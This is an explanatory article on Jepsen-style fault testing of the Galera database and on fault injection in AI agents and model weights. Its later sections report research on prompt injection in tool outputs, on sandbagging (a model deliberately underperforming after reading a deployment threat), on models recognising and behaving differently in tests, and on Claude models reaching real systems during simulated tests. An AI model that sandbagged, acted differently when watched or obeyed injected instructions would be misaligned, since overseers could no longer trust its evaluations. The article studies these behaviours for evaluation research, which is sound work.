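Galera has a setting that controls whether a node writes its log to disk before confirming a transaction. A value of 1 makes the node write first every time, and 0 lets it confirm without waiting. MariaDB's documentation recommended 0 for Galera, on the grounds that "inconsistencies can always be fixed by recovering from another node". Kingsbury started with that setting.

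In a one-minute run, the nemesis killed all three database processes at about the same time. Clients that read row 112 before and after the crash all found the number 51 in it, but what came after 51 changed:

| Seconds | Numbers after 51 in row 112 |
|---|---|
| 50.63 | 53 |
| 50.64 | 53, 56, 57, 58 |
| 50.66 | 53, 56, 57, 58, 71 |
| 65.73 | 158, 159 |
| 65.73 | 158, 159, 160 |

After the restart, 53, 56, 57, 58 and 71 were gone and never reappeared, although the cluster had acknowledged every transaction that appended them. New numbers appeared directly after 51. In total, the cluster lost nine numbers from three rows during the run.

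A checker can detect this without any information about the crash. In the RavenDB test, for example, 53 came right after 51 in one list, while 158 came right after 51 in another. These cannot both be versions of a single list that only grows by appending.

A flood, a cooling failure or a network bug can stop all the nodes together, and then, as with NATS, there is no other node to recover from. In this test, killing the database program was enough, even though the machines kept running.

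#### A rarer loss under the safer setting

With the setting at 1, losses became much less frequent but did not stop. In one run with both crashes and partitions, roughly 141 seconds after the start, the cluster lost about 19 seconds of writes to four rows. One of them, row 410, had contained 25 numbers, beginning with 17, 19 and 26. About 11 seconds later, a client found only 175 in it.

This happened once every few hours of testing, and Jepsen considers it unlikely to affect users in production. The report gives no cause. A tester who ran the same program for ten minutes would probably have concluded that the safer setting solved the problem.

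#### A lost update drawn as a cycle

Galera also allowed lost updates on healthy clusters. One transaction, T1, read row 468, found nothing there, and appended 3. Another, T2, appended 6 to the same row. Every later read that found values in the row began with 6, 3. Elle's graph for the pair is short:

```
         read-write: T1 did not see the 6
      +-------------------------------------+
      |                                     v
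 T1: read nothing,                    T2: append 6
     append 3
      ^                                     |
      +-------------------------------------+
         write-write: 6 comes before 3
```

T1 must come before T2 because T1 found the row empty, but T2 must come before T1 because the 6 is ahead of the 3. This cycle has exactly one read-write arrow, so it violates snapshot isolation. It also violates the formal definition of Repeatable Read, because both transactions looked up the row by its primary key.

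Both numbers are still in the list because the append added to whatever was there, which happened to preserve T2's change. Many programs instead read a value, calculate a new one and overwrite the old, which could have erased that change. If row 468 had held Alice's balance of $100, T1 could have read $100, T2 could have deposited $60 to make it $160, and T1 could then have written $130 for its own $30 deposit, leaving Alice $60 short. Jepsen did not run such a bank test in 2026 but expects that Galera would fail it. In a similar test in 2015, Galera both lost and created money because its developers had deliberately left out a check that snapshot isolation requires.

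Other researchers had found the same problem with a different checker. *Efficient Black-box Checking of Snapshot Isolation in Databases* (2023) introduced PolySI, which works with ordinary reads and writes instead of lists. PolySI found two transactions in Galera with MariaDB 10.7.3 that both read the value 4 and then overwrote it, without any injected faults. Galera's developers confirmed that their claim about lost updates was wrong and removed every mention of snapshot isolation from the documentation. Three tests over 11 years, with different programs and kinds of data, make it very unlikely that a mistake in Elle explains the 2026 result.

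#### Reads that were out of date

Every few minutes, again without any faults, a transaction missed a change that the cluster had already acknowledged. In one case, a transaction appended 9 to row 17693 and received confirmation. A second transaction then began and read the row as [1], without the 9. The second must come after the first in real time because it started later, but it must also come before the first because it didn't see the 9, so the two form another cycle.

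A customer who made a payment and reloaded the page could see the old balance. Serializability alone would permit this, but it would break a promise of instant copying and no lag.

Jepsen concluded that losing committed transactions made Galera weaker even than read uncommitted, and advised users to choose the setting of 1. All four problems were unresolved at publication. Jepsen described the work as a brief exploration, and it did not cover searches, slow networks, clock errors or disk faults.

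### When the checker is wrong

Checkers have bugs too. On 16 October 2026 Jepsen released version 0.3.15 of its software, which fixed what it called a major safety bug in rw-register, one of Elle's two main workloads. Transactions in this workload read and overwrite single values instead of appending to lists. Two faults in Bifurcan, a library of data structures that Elle uses, caused the bug.

A bug in the checker can make it report false violations or miss real ones. False reports are easier to catch, because a reported violation comes with evidence that a person can examine. Anyone can draw the two arrows for row 468 on paper and confirm that they form a cycle, without trusting Elle. A clean result comes with no such evidence, so the reader has to trust that the checker would have found a violation if there had been one.

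Earlier clean results that depended on rw-register are therefore uncertain until someone runs the corrected checker on the same histories. If the tester saved the histories, this usually takes little work, because nobody has to set up the database and cluster or inject the faults again. Jepsen's Galera report links to complete records of the runs it describes, so outsiders can recheck them too. If the tester kept only the verdict, someone has to repeat the whole test, and the old version of a hosted service may no longer exist. A report should give the version of the checker as well as the database, because the result depends on both.

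The bug notice concerns only rw-register, so it gives no direct reason to doubt results from lists, including those for Galera. Many databases have passed or failed on the list workload alone. Others had to be tested with registers. Kingsbury and Alvaro used registers for Dgraph because it had no list type, and the violations they found can still be checked by hand.

Jepsen (2024) fixed a rare bug in version 0.3.6 that could print operations in the history with the wrong data, which would mislead anyone verifying a cycle from the printout. PolySI's developers noticed that Elle was presented as checking strong session snapshot isolation but lacked the necessary test. Kingsbury confirmed the gap and added a search for cycles whose read-write arrows are never adjacent.

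Some of the checkers' limits are deliberate. In *Making Transaction Isolation Checking Practical*, Zhang, Mu and Tan (2026) point out that most checkers require unique values, but one known bug in MariaDB appears only when two transactions write the same value. A test that writes only unique values to suit a fast checker would never trigger that bug. Their checker, Boomslang, supports repeated values, key-range searches and several other operations, but it sometimes takes too long to finish.

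Zhang, Mu and Tan also write that some of Elle's modes are "not sound", meaning that they can pass a history that contains a violation. Kingsbury and Alvaro use the word differently. They proved that Elle is sound in the sense that it never reports a violation that isn't there. Someone comparing checkers should ask about both kinds of error rather than rely on the word "sound".

### How to test a checker

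The most direct way to test a checker is to give it histories with known violations. Elle's test suite includes anomalies that were not found in the four databases, such as cycles made only of write-write arrows. PolySI rejected all 2,477 bad histories in a collection from older versions of CockroachDB, MySQL with Galera and YugabyteDB. Boomslang found the violations in 18 histories from real systems, taking less than 26 seconds for each.

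Those numbers are encouraging, but the collections came from known bugs, so they provide little evidence about whether a checker would catch a kind of anomaly that every earlier checker missed. The 2,477 histories may also include many copies of the same few problems, in which case they amount to fewer than 2,477 independent tests.

Testing the checker also requires valid histories, to confirm that it accepts them. PolySI's developers took theirs from PostgreSQL. This was a sensible but imperfect choice, since Jepsen found a serializability bug in PostgreSQL in 2020. A small simulated database that runs one transaction at a time is slower and less realistic, but its histories are correct by design.

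Proofs help too, but they can contain mistakes. Lee and Mathur found errors in a published result that seemed to give a fast method for checking a wide class of data structures, and they doubt the errors can be easily fixed. Even a correct proof covers only the method, not the code that implements it. A proof about dependency graphs would not have found the Bifurcan faults, which were in a library.

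Running two independent checkers on the same history can catch errors in the checkers' code. If one passes the history and the other reports a cycle, a person can examine the cycle and decide which checker is right. PolySI needed at most four hours for a million transactions, so using two checkers is practical even for long runs when speed isn't important.

A tester who has only one checker can still test it before relying on a clean result. The tester removes one acknowledged number from the middle of a late read in the history that passed and runs the checker again, then restores the number, swaps two others, and runs it once more. If the checker passes either altered history, its original verdict is weak evidence that the database behaved correctly. An AI model that grades other models' answers should likewise first be tested on some answers with deliberately planted errors.

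## Injecting faults into AI agents and models

An AI agent that books flights or updates customer records depends on other programs, which time out, crash and return old data much as database nodes do. Researchers have therefore begun to test agents the way Jepsen tests databases, by causing failures and checking the results.

Outside evaluators can inject faults into tool calls fairly easily because they usually supply the tools. Even with a closed model, whose network links they can't cut, the replies to tool calls pass through their own software. Many agents exchange requests and replies with tools in a common format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A small program between the agent and the tool can act as a nemesis for tool calls by delaying a reply, replacing it with an error or changing a number in it.

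### Tools that fail and tools that return bad data

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), an early test, gave AI agents 20 small tasks, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and made 15% to 20% of their tool calls go wrong. The agents were built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. After each task, a program compared the final records with what the task required. The flight task passed only if the records showed a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the flight that cost 300, not the one that cost 500.

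Of the 80 runs with each type of fault, 79 passed with timeouts alone, 78 with incomplete replies, 77 with a mixture of faults, and 75 with rate limits, where a tool refuses to answer because it has received too many requests. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but a gap of four runs in 80 could easily be chance. Rewording the tasks lowered pass rates more. Gemini's fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta added synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through, and to 84% when tool faults were added as well. Gupta also writes that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest drop in the reported pass rates is about 13 points.

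*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests agents on faults that produce an error message, such as timeouts and rate limits, and on faults that don't, such as out-of-date figures. Its library has 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios each. AgentCheck first runs the agent with working tools and records every reply from them. It then runs the same task again, playing back the recorded replies but changing one. If the agent behaves differently from that point on, the changed reply is the likely cause. Database testers can rarely compare two runs on real machines this cleanly.

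| Agent | Failed tools, passes of 40 | Bad data, passes of 40 | Attacks, passes of 40 | Total of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same scores with two harnesses) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

The attacks place hidden instructions or false claims in a tool's output or description. Every agent did worst on bad data. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, 1.21 billion, with the year in a separate field. Three of the five agents reported that figure as current. Nothing crashed, and a user without another source would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

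Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. Repeating failed calls raised its passes on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to all 10. It didn't help with stale data, where passes went from 4 to 3, because a stale reply doesn't trigger a retry. Retries also fixed every permission error, but this result seems to overstate their benefit. AgentCheck changes only one reply, so the second request probably reached a working tool, whereas a real server would normally refuse again.

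The researchers wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Small differences between agents mean little, because Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison but only 72 when the researchers reran it as a baseline for the fixes.

### Temporary faults, permanent faults and larger models

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the mix of faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on real problem reports. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that provide MCP tools and used GPT-4o to classify the failures. In this mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed content, and 10% are delays or missing replies. About 91% of the faults are permanent, meaning they recur on every later call.

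The researchers gave 25 tasks to two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which is roughly six times larger. They used three agent frameworks and three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with faults), and ran each combination three times, for 1,350 runs. A model judge scored the results. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

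This seems to contradict *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which made 20% of tool calls fail and found that most of its 15 models lost almost no accuracy. The paper defines fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1, and most models scored close to 1.

The most likely explanation is that the faults lasted for different lengths of time. If each call independently has a 20% chance of failing, three attempts in a row will all fail less than 1% of the time (0.2³). If the tool is permanently broken, a hundred attempts are no better than one. The task may then be impossible, and the agent's completion score will fall however sensibly it behaves. An evaluator should report temporary and permanent faults separately, and should count an honest report of failure as a pass when the tool can't recover. AgentCheck's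 rules for failed tools already do this.

Iannillo and colleagues also found that the larger model was no better at handling faults. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller model, and it completed 91.1% of the runs that had injected faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. This is good evidence that size doesn't guarantee fault tolerance, but it only weakly supports the claim that size makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share kept runs from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 better. Both models also belong to one family, and the larger one was exposed to slightly more faults per run.

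The agent framework may matter more than the model's size, but the evidence for this is also borderline. Runs with one framework had 8.6 faults on average, while runs with the others had about two, so it's hard to tell whether a framework did well because it handled errors well or because it had fewer to handle.

No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with the injector switched on, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding these runs raises the measured drop in the score from 60% to 67%. Including them overstates fault tolerance, as would counting a database test as passed when the planned partition never happened.

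*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes recovery software that picks a response to suit the fault, such as retrying after a timeout or fetching new data when the old data is stale. On 100 tasks with injected faults, the software completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retries alone. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. The same researchers chose the faults and wrote the software that had to recognise them, so the advantage could well be smaller with unfamiliar tools.

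### Anomalies where agents meet tools

A timeout may also leave the agent unable to tell whether the tool did what it asked. A database test can record the outcome as "unknown" and move on, but an agent has to decide what to do next. Suppose it pays an invoice and gets no reply. If it pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice. If it assumes success and closes the order, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, the supplier may refund money that never arrived.

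Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, classify such problems much as database theory classifies anomalies in histories. Their histories record what happened in the outside world separately from what the agent's software observed. A payment either happened or didn't, while the software may have observed "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". They list eight anomalies:

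| Anomaly | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent repeats an unanswered payment and pays twice | A request number that lets the tool recognise a repeat |
| Missing effect | The agent closes an order that nobody has paid for | A way to ask the tool what happened |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it paid | A refund that the tool makes only if the payment exists |
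| Residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't cancel the flight | A temporary hold, or a cancellation that works |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before approval, and the approval never comes | A way to prepare the letter without sending it |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose booking the agent later cancels | A record of which actions depend on which |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to one file | A program that puts the changes in order |
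| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer, which the agent then withdraws | Control over who sees the offer before it is final |

An agent can produce a wrong result even when every tool call succeeds. In one example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the agent then notices the overspend and cancels the hotel, which leaves the user with a nonrefundable flight.

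An evaluator can use the table as a list of patterns to look for, like the cycles that Elle reports. The table is less firmly established than the database version because Trofimov and Novikov leave the formal proofs for later work. It also excludes plain mistakes, such as booking a trip to the wrong city.

Database theory needs some adapting for AI agents. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, points out that an agent may take seconds or minutes between reading data and acting on it, and nothing locks the data in the meantime. Its available tools can also change during a task. An agent also can't undo a sent email the way a database can undo an unfinished transaction.

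Checking for these anomalies depends on the information the tools provide. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers listed in the official MCP registry. The format has standard labels for tools that only read data, that destroy data, that are safe to call twice or that interact with the outside world. It has no standard label for a request number, a way to look up an earlier call, or an undo. One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Of the remaining tools, 47% had no labels. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so some may be safer than their descriptions suggest.

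### Preventing duplicates is different from recovering

An evaluator who builds the test's tools can solve this problem by keeping a record at the target, the system that the agent's actions change. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, did this with a small database of alerts, support tickets and cases. The target logged every change separately from the agent software's own log, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the software had recorded.

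Xu's experiment tests only the software around the model. Before the trials, Xu collected 96 replies from two models for 24 invented cases, then used those replies throughout instead of running a model. A live model might have looked up the ticket before trying again, or told the user that everything had worked.

The full version of the software has several safeguards. Before sending an action, it writes an entry in a log on disk, which Xu calls the ledger. It also attaches a key calculated from the action's identity and content. The target won't carry out two actions with the same key, so the request is idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. After a crash, the software checks with the target whether the action took place, a step called reconciliation. Xu compared the full version with three simpler ones that lacked these safeguards, and with versions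 that had some of them removed.

The experiment had 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, with ten classes of fault and some trials without faults. Xu compared the versions on 200 trials per platform. In these trials, either the software crashed after the target had made the change but before the software had recorded it, or the same request arrived twice. On each platform, the full version repeated no effects, while each of the simpler versions repeated 117.

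Xu then removed only reconciliation. The target still rejected every repeat, so there were again no duplicates in 200 trials. But in all 100 trials where the crash came after the change and before it was recorded, the software could not tell whether the change had happened. The full version always resolved this uncertainty. In the invoice example, removing reconciliation would not cause a second payment, but nobody could safely close the order.

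When Xu removed the ledger and the steps that depend on it, all 170 changes in the relevant trials were missing a final entry in the software's records, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. Xu removed four features together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Duplication also depended on the kind of action. In a follow-up experiment, Xu dropped or delayed the target's replies, and the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. They repeated every new alert and ticket update, but never a change to a case's status. The target accepted a status change only if the case still had the expected earlier status, which the first attempt had already changed. A tester who tried only status changes would have found no duplicates in any version.

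The safeguards slowed the system so much that the full version completed about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. The full version also does not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu injected faults into the step that saves evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The headline comparison of 0 with 117 partly follows from the design, since the simpler versions could not recognise a repeat. Comparing the versions with and without reconciliation is more informative because they differ in only one step. However, thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases, the same team wrote the software and the target, and Xu holds a patent on a related system. The data and code are not public, so outsiders can't recheck the records as they can with Jepsen's histories.

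### Flipping bits in a model's weights

A tester can also inject faults into the model itself if its weights are open. Computers store weights as bits, and a hardware fault can flip some of them. Error-correcting memory typically repairs a single flipped bit, so in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the damage in place for the whole run. They completed 6,814 runs on 218 tasks with three models, and about 4,300 of those runs had a fault.

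Most of these faults did little harm to accuracy. On a set of smart-home tasks, one model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, though its average output grew 51% longer. Nearly all the extra text came from token storms, in which the model repeats one fragment until it reaches a limit. No agent recovered from a token storm. After a badly formed tool call, agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Some made a new call when they found that nothing had changed, and others compared the failed call with the tool's description.

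A few faults produced fluent text and valid tool calls with a wrong number or a wrong recipient. Checking only the format of a call would miss these errors, but comparing the final records with the task could catch them.

The researchers also measured how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in tool replies. On average, the faults barely changed this rate. They then took one fault that had caused an agent to obey such instructions and ran the same damaged model on every test. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, and in tasks based on the chat program Slack the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The model's ordinary performance stayed about the same, so a standard capability test would not have revealed the damage. Because the researchers chose this fault for the harm it had done, these results don't show what a typical fault does.

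In a separate test of harmful decisions, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for one model and fell slightly for the other two. Rubey and colleagues say that more rigorous statistics would help separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

### Adding noise to reveal hidden abilities

Random changes to a model's weights might also expose sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities. The developer may have trained the model to do this, or the model may do it without being instructed to. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that such noise should worsen the performance of a model that is not sandbagging, but might disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the ability being hidden.

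They added random noise to the weights, starting at zero and increasing the standard deviation σ in steps of 0.0001 up to 0.01, and tested the model at each step. If *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score with it, the improvement ratio is

φ = *m* / *b*.

They repeated this with five sets of random noise and kept the largest ratio. Average ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that weren't sandbagging and between 1.18 and 10.3 for those that were. Most of the sandbagging models had been instructed to answer badly or trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large had neither, but it did worse after finding a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. Noise raised its score by about half.

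The largest ratios are weaker evidence of a hidden ability than they seem. A score can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.3 means the model started below 10%. That score came from multiple-choice questions on school science, where guessing among four options would get about 25%. Noise that only made the answers random would therefore have more than doubled the score. Results on mathematics questions without answer options, such as Mistral Large's, are better evidence.

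A year later, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) described a tougher test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify those two. With access to the models' answers and internal activity, the second team caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. When it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

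The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they already knew the answers. They saw some promise in it, but no strong evidence that it would have changed the result. Training on a single correct example of the task worked better and restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove sandbagging. All of these methods require permission to alter or train the model, which outside evaluators of closed models rarely have.

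### Checks that need no answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions among a model's answers, as Elle does within a history. They wanted to test models on questions where people can't reliably mark the answers, such as forecasts. If a model gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, at least one answer is wrong, whether or not it rains.

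The researchers found contradictions in three areas. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, which is impossible. A model making bail decisions sometimes released a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal history.

A contradiction, like an anomaly in a history, proves that something is wrong but doesn't show which answer is at fault. The absence of contradictions proves much less, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is useless but never breaks the rule about rain.

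The simplest consistency check is to give the model the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents each task five times. If *p* is the share of successes on one task, they score its consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²

and average this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because the measure deliberately ignores ability. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

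The researchers tested models ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them had low consistency, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice where possible. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. Many models were also sensitive to harmless changes in wording, as Gupta had found. An evaluator who runs each task only once may therefore mistake a lucky run for a dependable ability, or blame an injected fault for a failure that would have happened anyway.

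Repeated runs also show whether a model misses the same questions each time or makes mistakes at random. Suppose a model gets 97% of an exam's questions right on a single try, then takes the exam five times. If it always misses the same 3%, it will get 97% of the questions right all five times. If it instead has a 3% chance of missing any question on each try, it will get only about 86% (0.97⁵) right all five times.

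### Fixed rules and model judges

Fault injection suits AI agents best when their actions change something a program can inspect, such as money, records or files. A test of an agent that handles refunds could require exactly one refund, of the right amount, to the right account, with no other record changed. The evaluator could drop the reply after the refund goes through, or give the agent an outdated balance, and then check the target's log against the same rule.

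Such rules can be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the models' measured accuracy rose significantly. But a person can read a faulty rule, correct it and reapply it to the saved records.

No simple rule can decide whether an agent warned the user clearly enough or gave a misleading account of a failure, so evaluators usually ask another model to judge. AgentCheck's judge labelled whether agents had noticed a fault, how they had responded and whether they had expressed uncertainty. Its agreement with two people ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, about the same as the two people's agreement with each other (0.66 to 0.85). On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two labels were equally common, 0.69 would mean agreeing on about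 85% of cases.

The judge looks fairly reliable by those figures, but it did worse as a substitute for AgentCheck's fixed rules. DeepSeek failed the rules in 15 of 120 scenarios (12.5%), while the judge flagged it for treating faulty or malicious data as correct in 55%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, and Mazumder and Lia regard the judge's figure as an upper limit.

Judges can be too generous as well. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent converted units from memory instead of using the tools. The judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for tool use. When faults were injected, runs that scored below 2 for tool use received 16% of all the credit for fulfilling tasks.

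Rabanser and colleagues also relied on a model to find safety violations, such as unauthorised account changes, and list this as a limitation. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a program could often have checked against the records.

An evaluator can sometimes replace a judgement with a rule by changing the task. For example, the agent could have to finish by reporting whether it made the refund, on a form that allows only "yes", "no" or "unknown". A program can compare that answer with the target's log, leaving the judge to assess only the wording of the message to the customer.

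## Deciding what a passed test shows

A clean result needs more interpretation than a violation. Jepsen explains in its policy on published reports that its experiments can prove errors exist but not that they are absent, so a clean run can only "suggest that a system is less likely to fail". Real machines exchange messages slowly, so a test tries only a small fraction of the orders in which messages could arrive, even if its random partitions separate every pair of nodes. The checker may also have missed a violation.

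Under some assumptions, a tester can calculate how much a clean result is worth.

### What 300 clean trials support

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is about 5%. So a system with a true failure rate of 1% or higher would get through 300 trials without a failure at most about one time in 20.

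The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | About 30 | 30 minutes |
| Under 1% | About 300 | 5 hours |
| Under 0.1% | About 3,000 | 2 days |
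| Under one in a million | About 3 million | 5.7 years |

The bound does not mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a claim of "under 1%". Throwing out the batch that contains the failure and starting again invalidates the calculation. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 100 trials has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and someone who runs five batches has about a 90% chance of getting at least one such batch to publish. A report should therefore list every batch, including the abandoned ones.

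Failing to refute a claim is also weaker than supporting it. In the earlier example, a coding model was claimed to destroy data in at most 1% of tasks. At the 95% level, 16 or more failures in a test of 1,000 tasks would refute that claim, but only 4 or fewer would support it. If the model fails between 5 and 15 times, the test was too small to decide, and the evaluator should report that rather than a pass.

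### Faults that take hours to appear

Some failures depend on running time more than on the number of requests. If a fault occurs at random moments, on average once every *T* hours, a test of *t* hours misses it with probability e^(−*t*/*T*). For a fault that occurs every three hours on average, a one-hour test has about a 72% chance of missing it, and a ten-minute test has about a 95% chance. The tester would need to run the test for nine hours to reduce that chance to about 5%.

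MariaDB Galera Cluster's rarer data loss was about this hard to find, appearing once every few hours of testing. Even nine hours may not be enough if they are split into one-hour runs. Some bugs appear only after a program has been running for a long time, for example when a log fills up, and restarting the cluster every hour would keep them from appearing.

All these figures depend on the assumptions that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. A careful tester can usually come close enough to meeting these assumptions for a database, but each one is harder to defend for an AI model.

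### Do the trials resemble real use?

Jepsen sets its own request rate to bring out concurrency errors, and it causes far more faults than most clusters ever suffer. Its results therefore don't show how often customers will lose data, but a clean run under such harsh conditions is reassuring about milder ones.

Harsh conditions are much harder to define for a language model. People use models for an enormous range of tasks, and the mix changes from month to month. If an evaluator draws 300 ordinary conversations at random and finds no failures, the result supports a failure rate under 1% in ordinary conversations, but gives almost no information about how often the model fails when users are trying to make it fail.

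A search through records has the same weakness, because it covers only the records someone thought to include. After Claude models entered real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations, Anthropic looked for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in that set.

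Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The second search is much better evidence, mainly because it covered many more kinds of records. How much better depends on how reliably it would have detected another incident. It found all four known incidents, but a method that detects only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like.

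### How many separate trials were there?

Evaluators often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose a model completes 50 scenarios 20 times each without a failure. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%. But a model that handles a scenario safely once will probably do so again, so repeat runs of a scenario add less information than the first.

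Statisticians usually adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 95 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 50, and the bound is 6%.

An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to support a claim of a low failure rate should therefore usually write new scenarios rather than repeat old ones, although repeats are still useful for measuring consistency.

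### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A database normally cannot detect a Jepsen test, and its code would run the same way if it could. Language models can often detect that they are being tested, and this ability, called evaluation awareness, could make a clean result nearly worthless as evidence.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. In the remaining tests, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate *q*. Only (1 − *r*)*n* of the *n* clean trials then provide any information about *q*, so the upper bound becomes

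*q* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*).

If the model recognises half of the tests, 300 clean trials support an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound rises to 10%. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound. The true bound could be weaker than the formula gives, because tests that offer an obvious opportunity to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The researchers showed each transcript to a model with up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and used the share of answers that pointed to a test as the transcript's score. The models achieved an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher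 score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC of all, and Anthropic has since replaced it with stronger models.

Even these scores may be too low. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, as earlier researchers had done, could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. Their benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted or what it does next.

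*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one module to translate a model's internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Evaluators who search only a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore undercount such cases.

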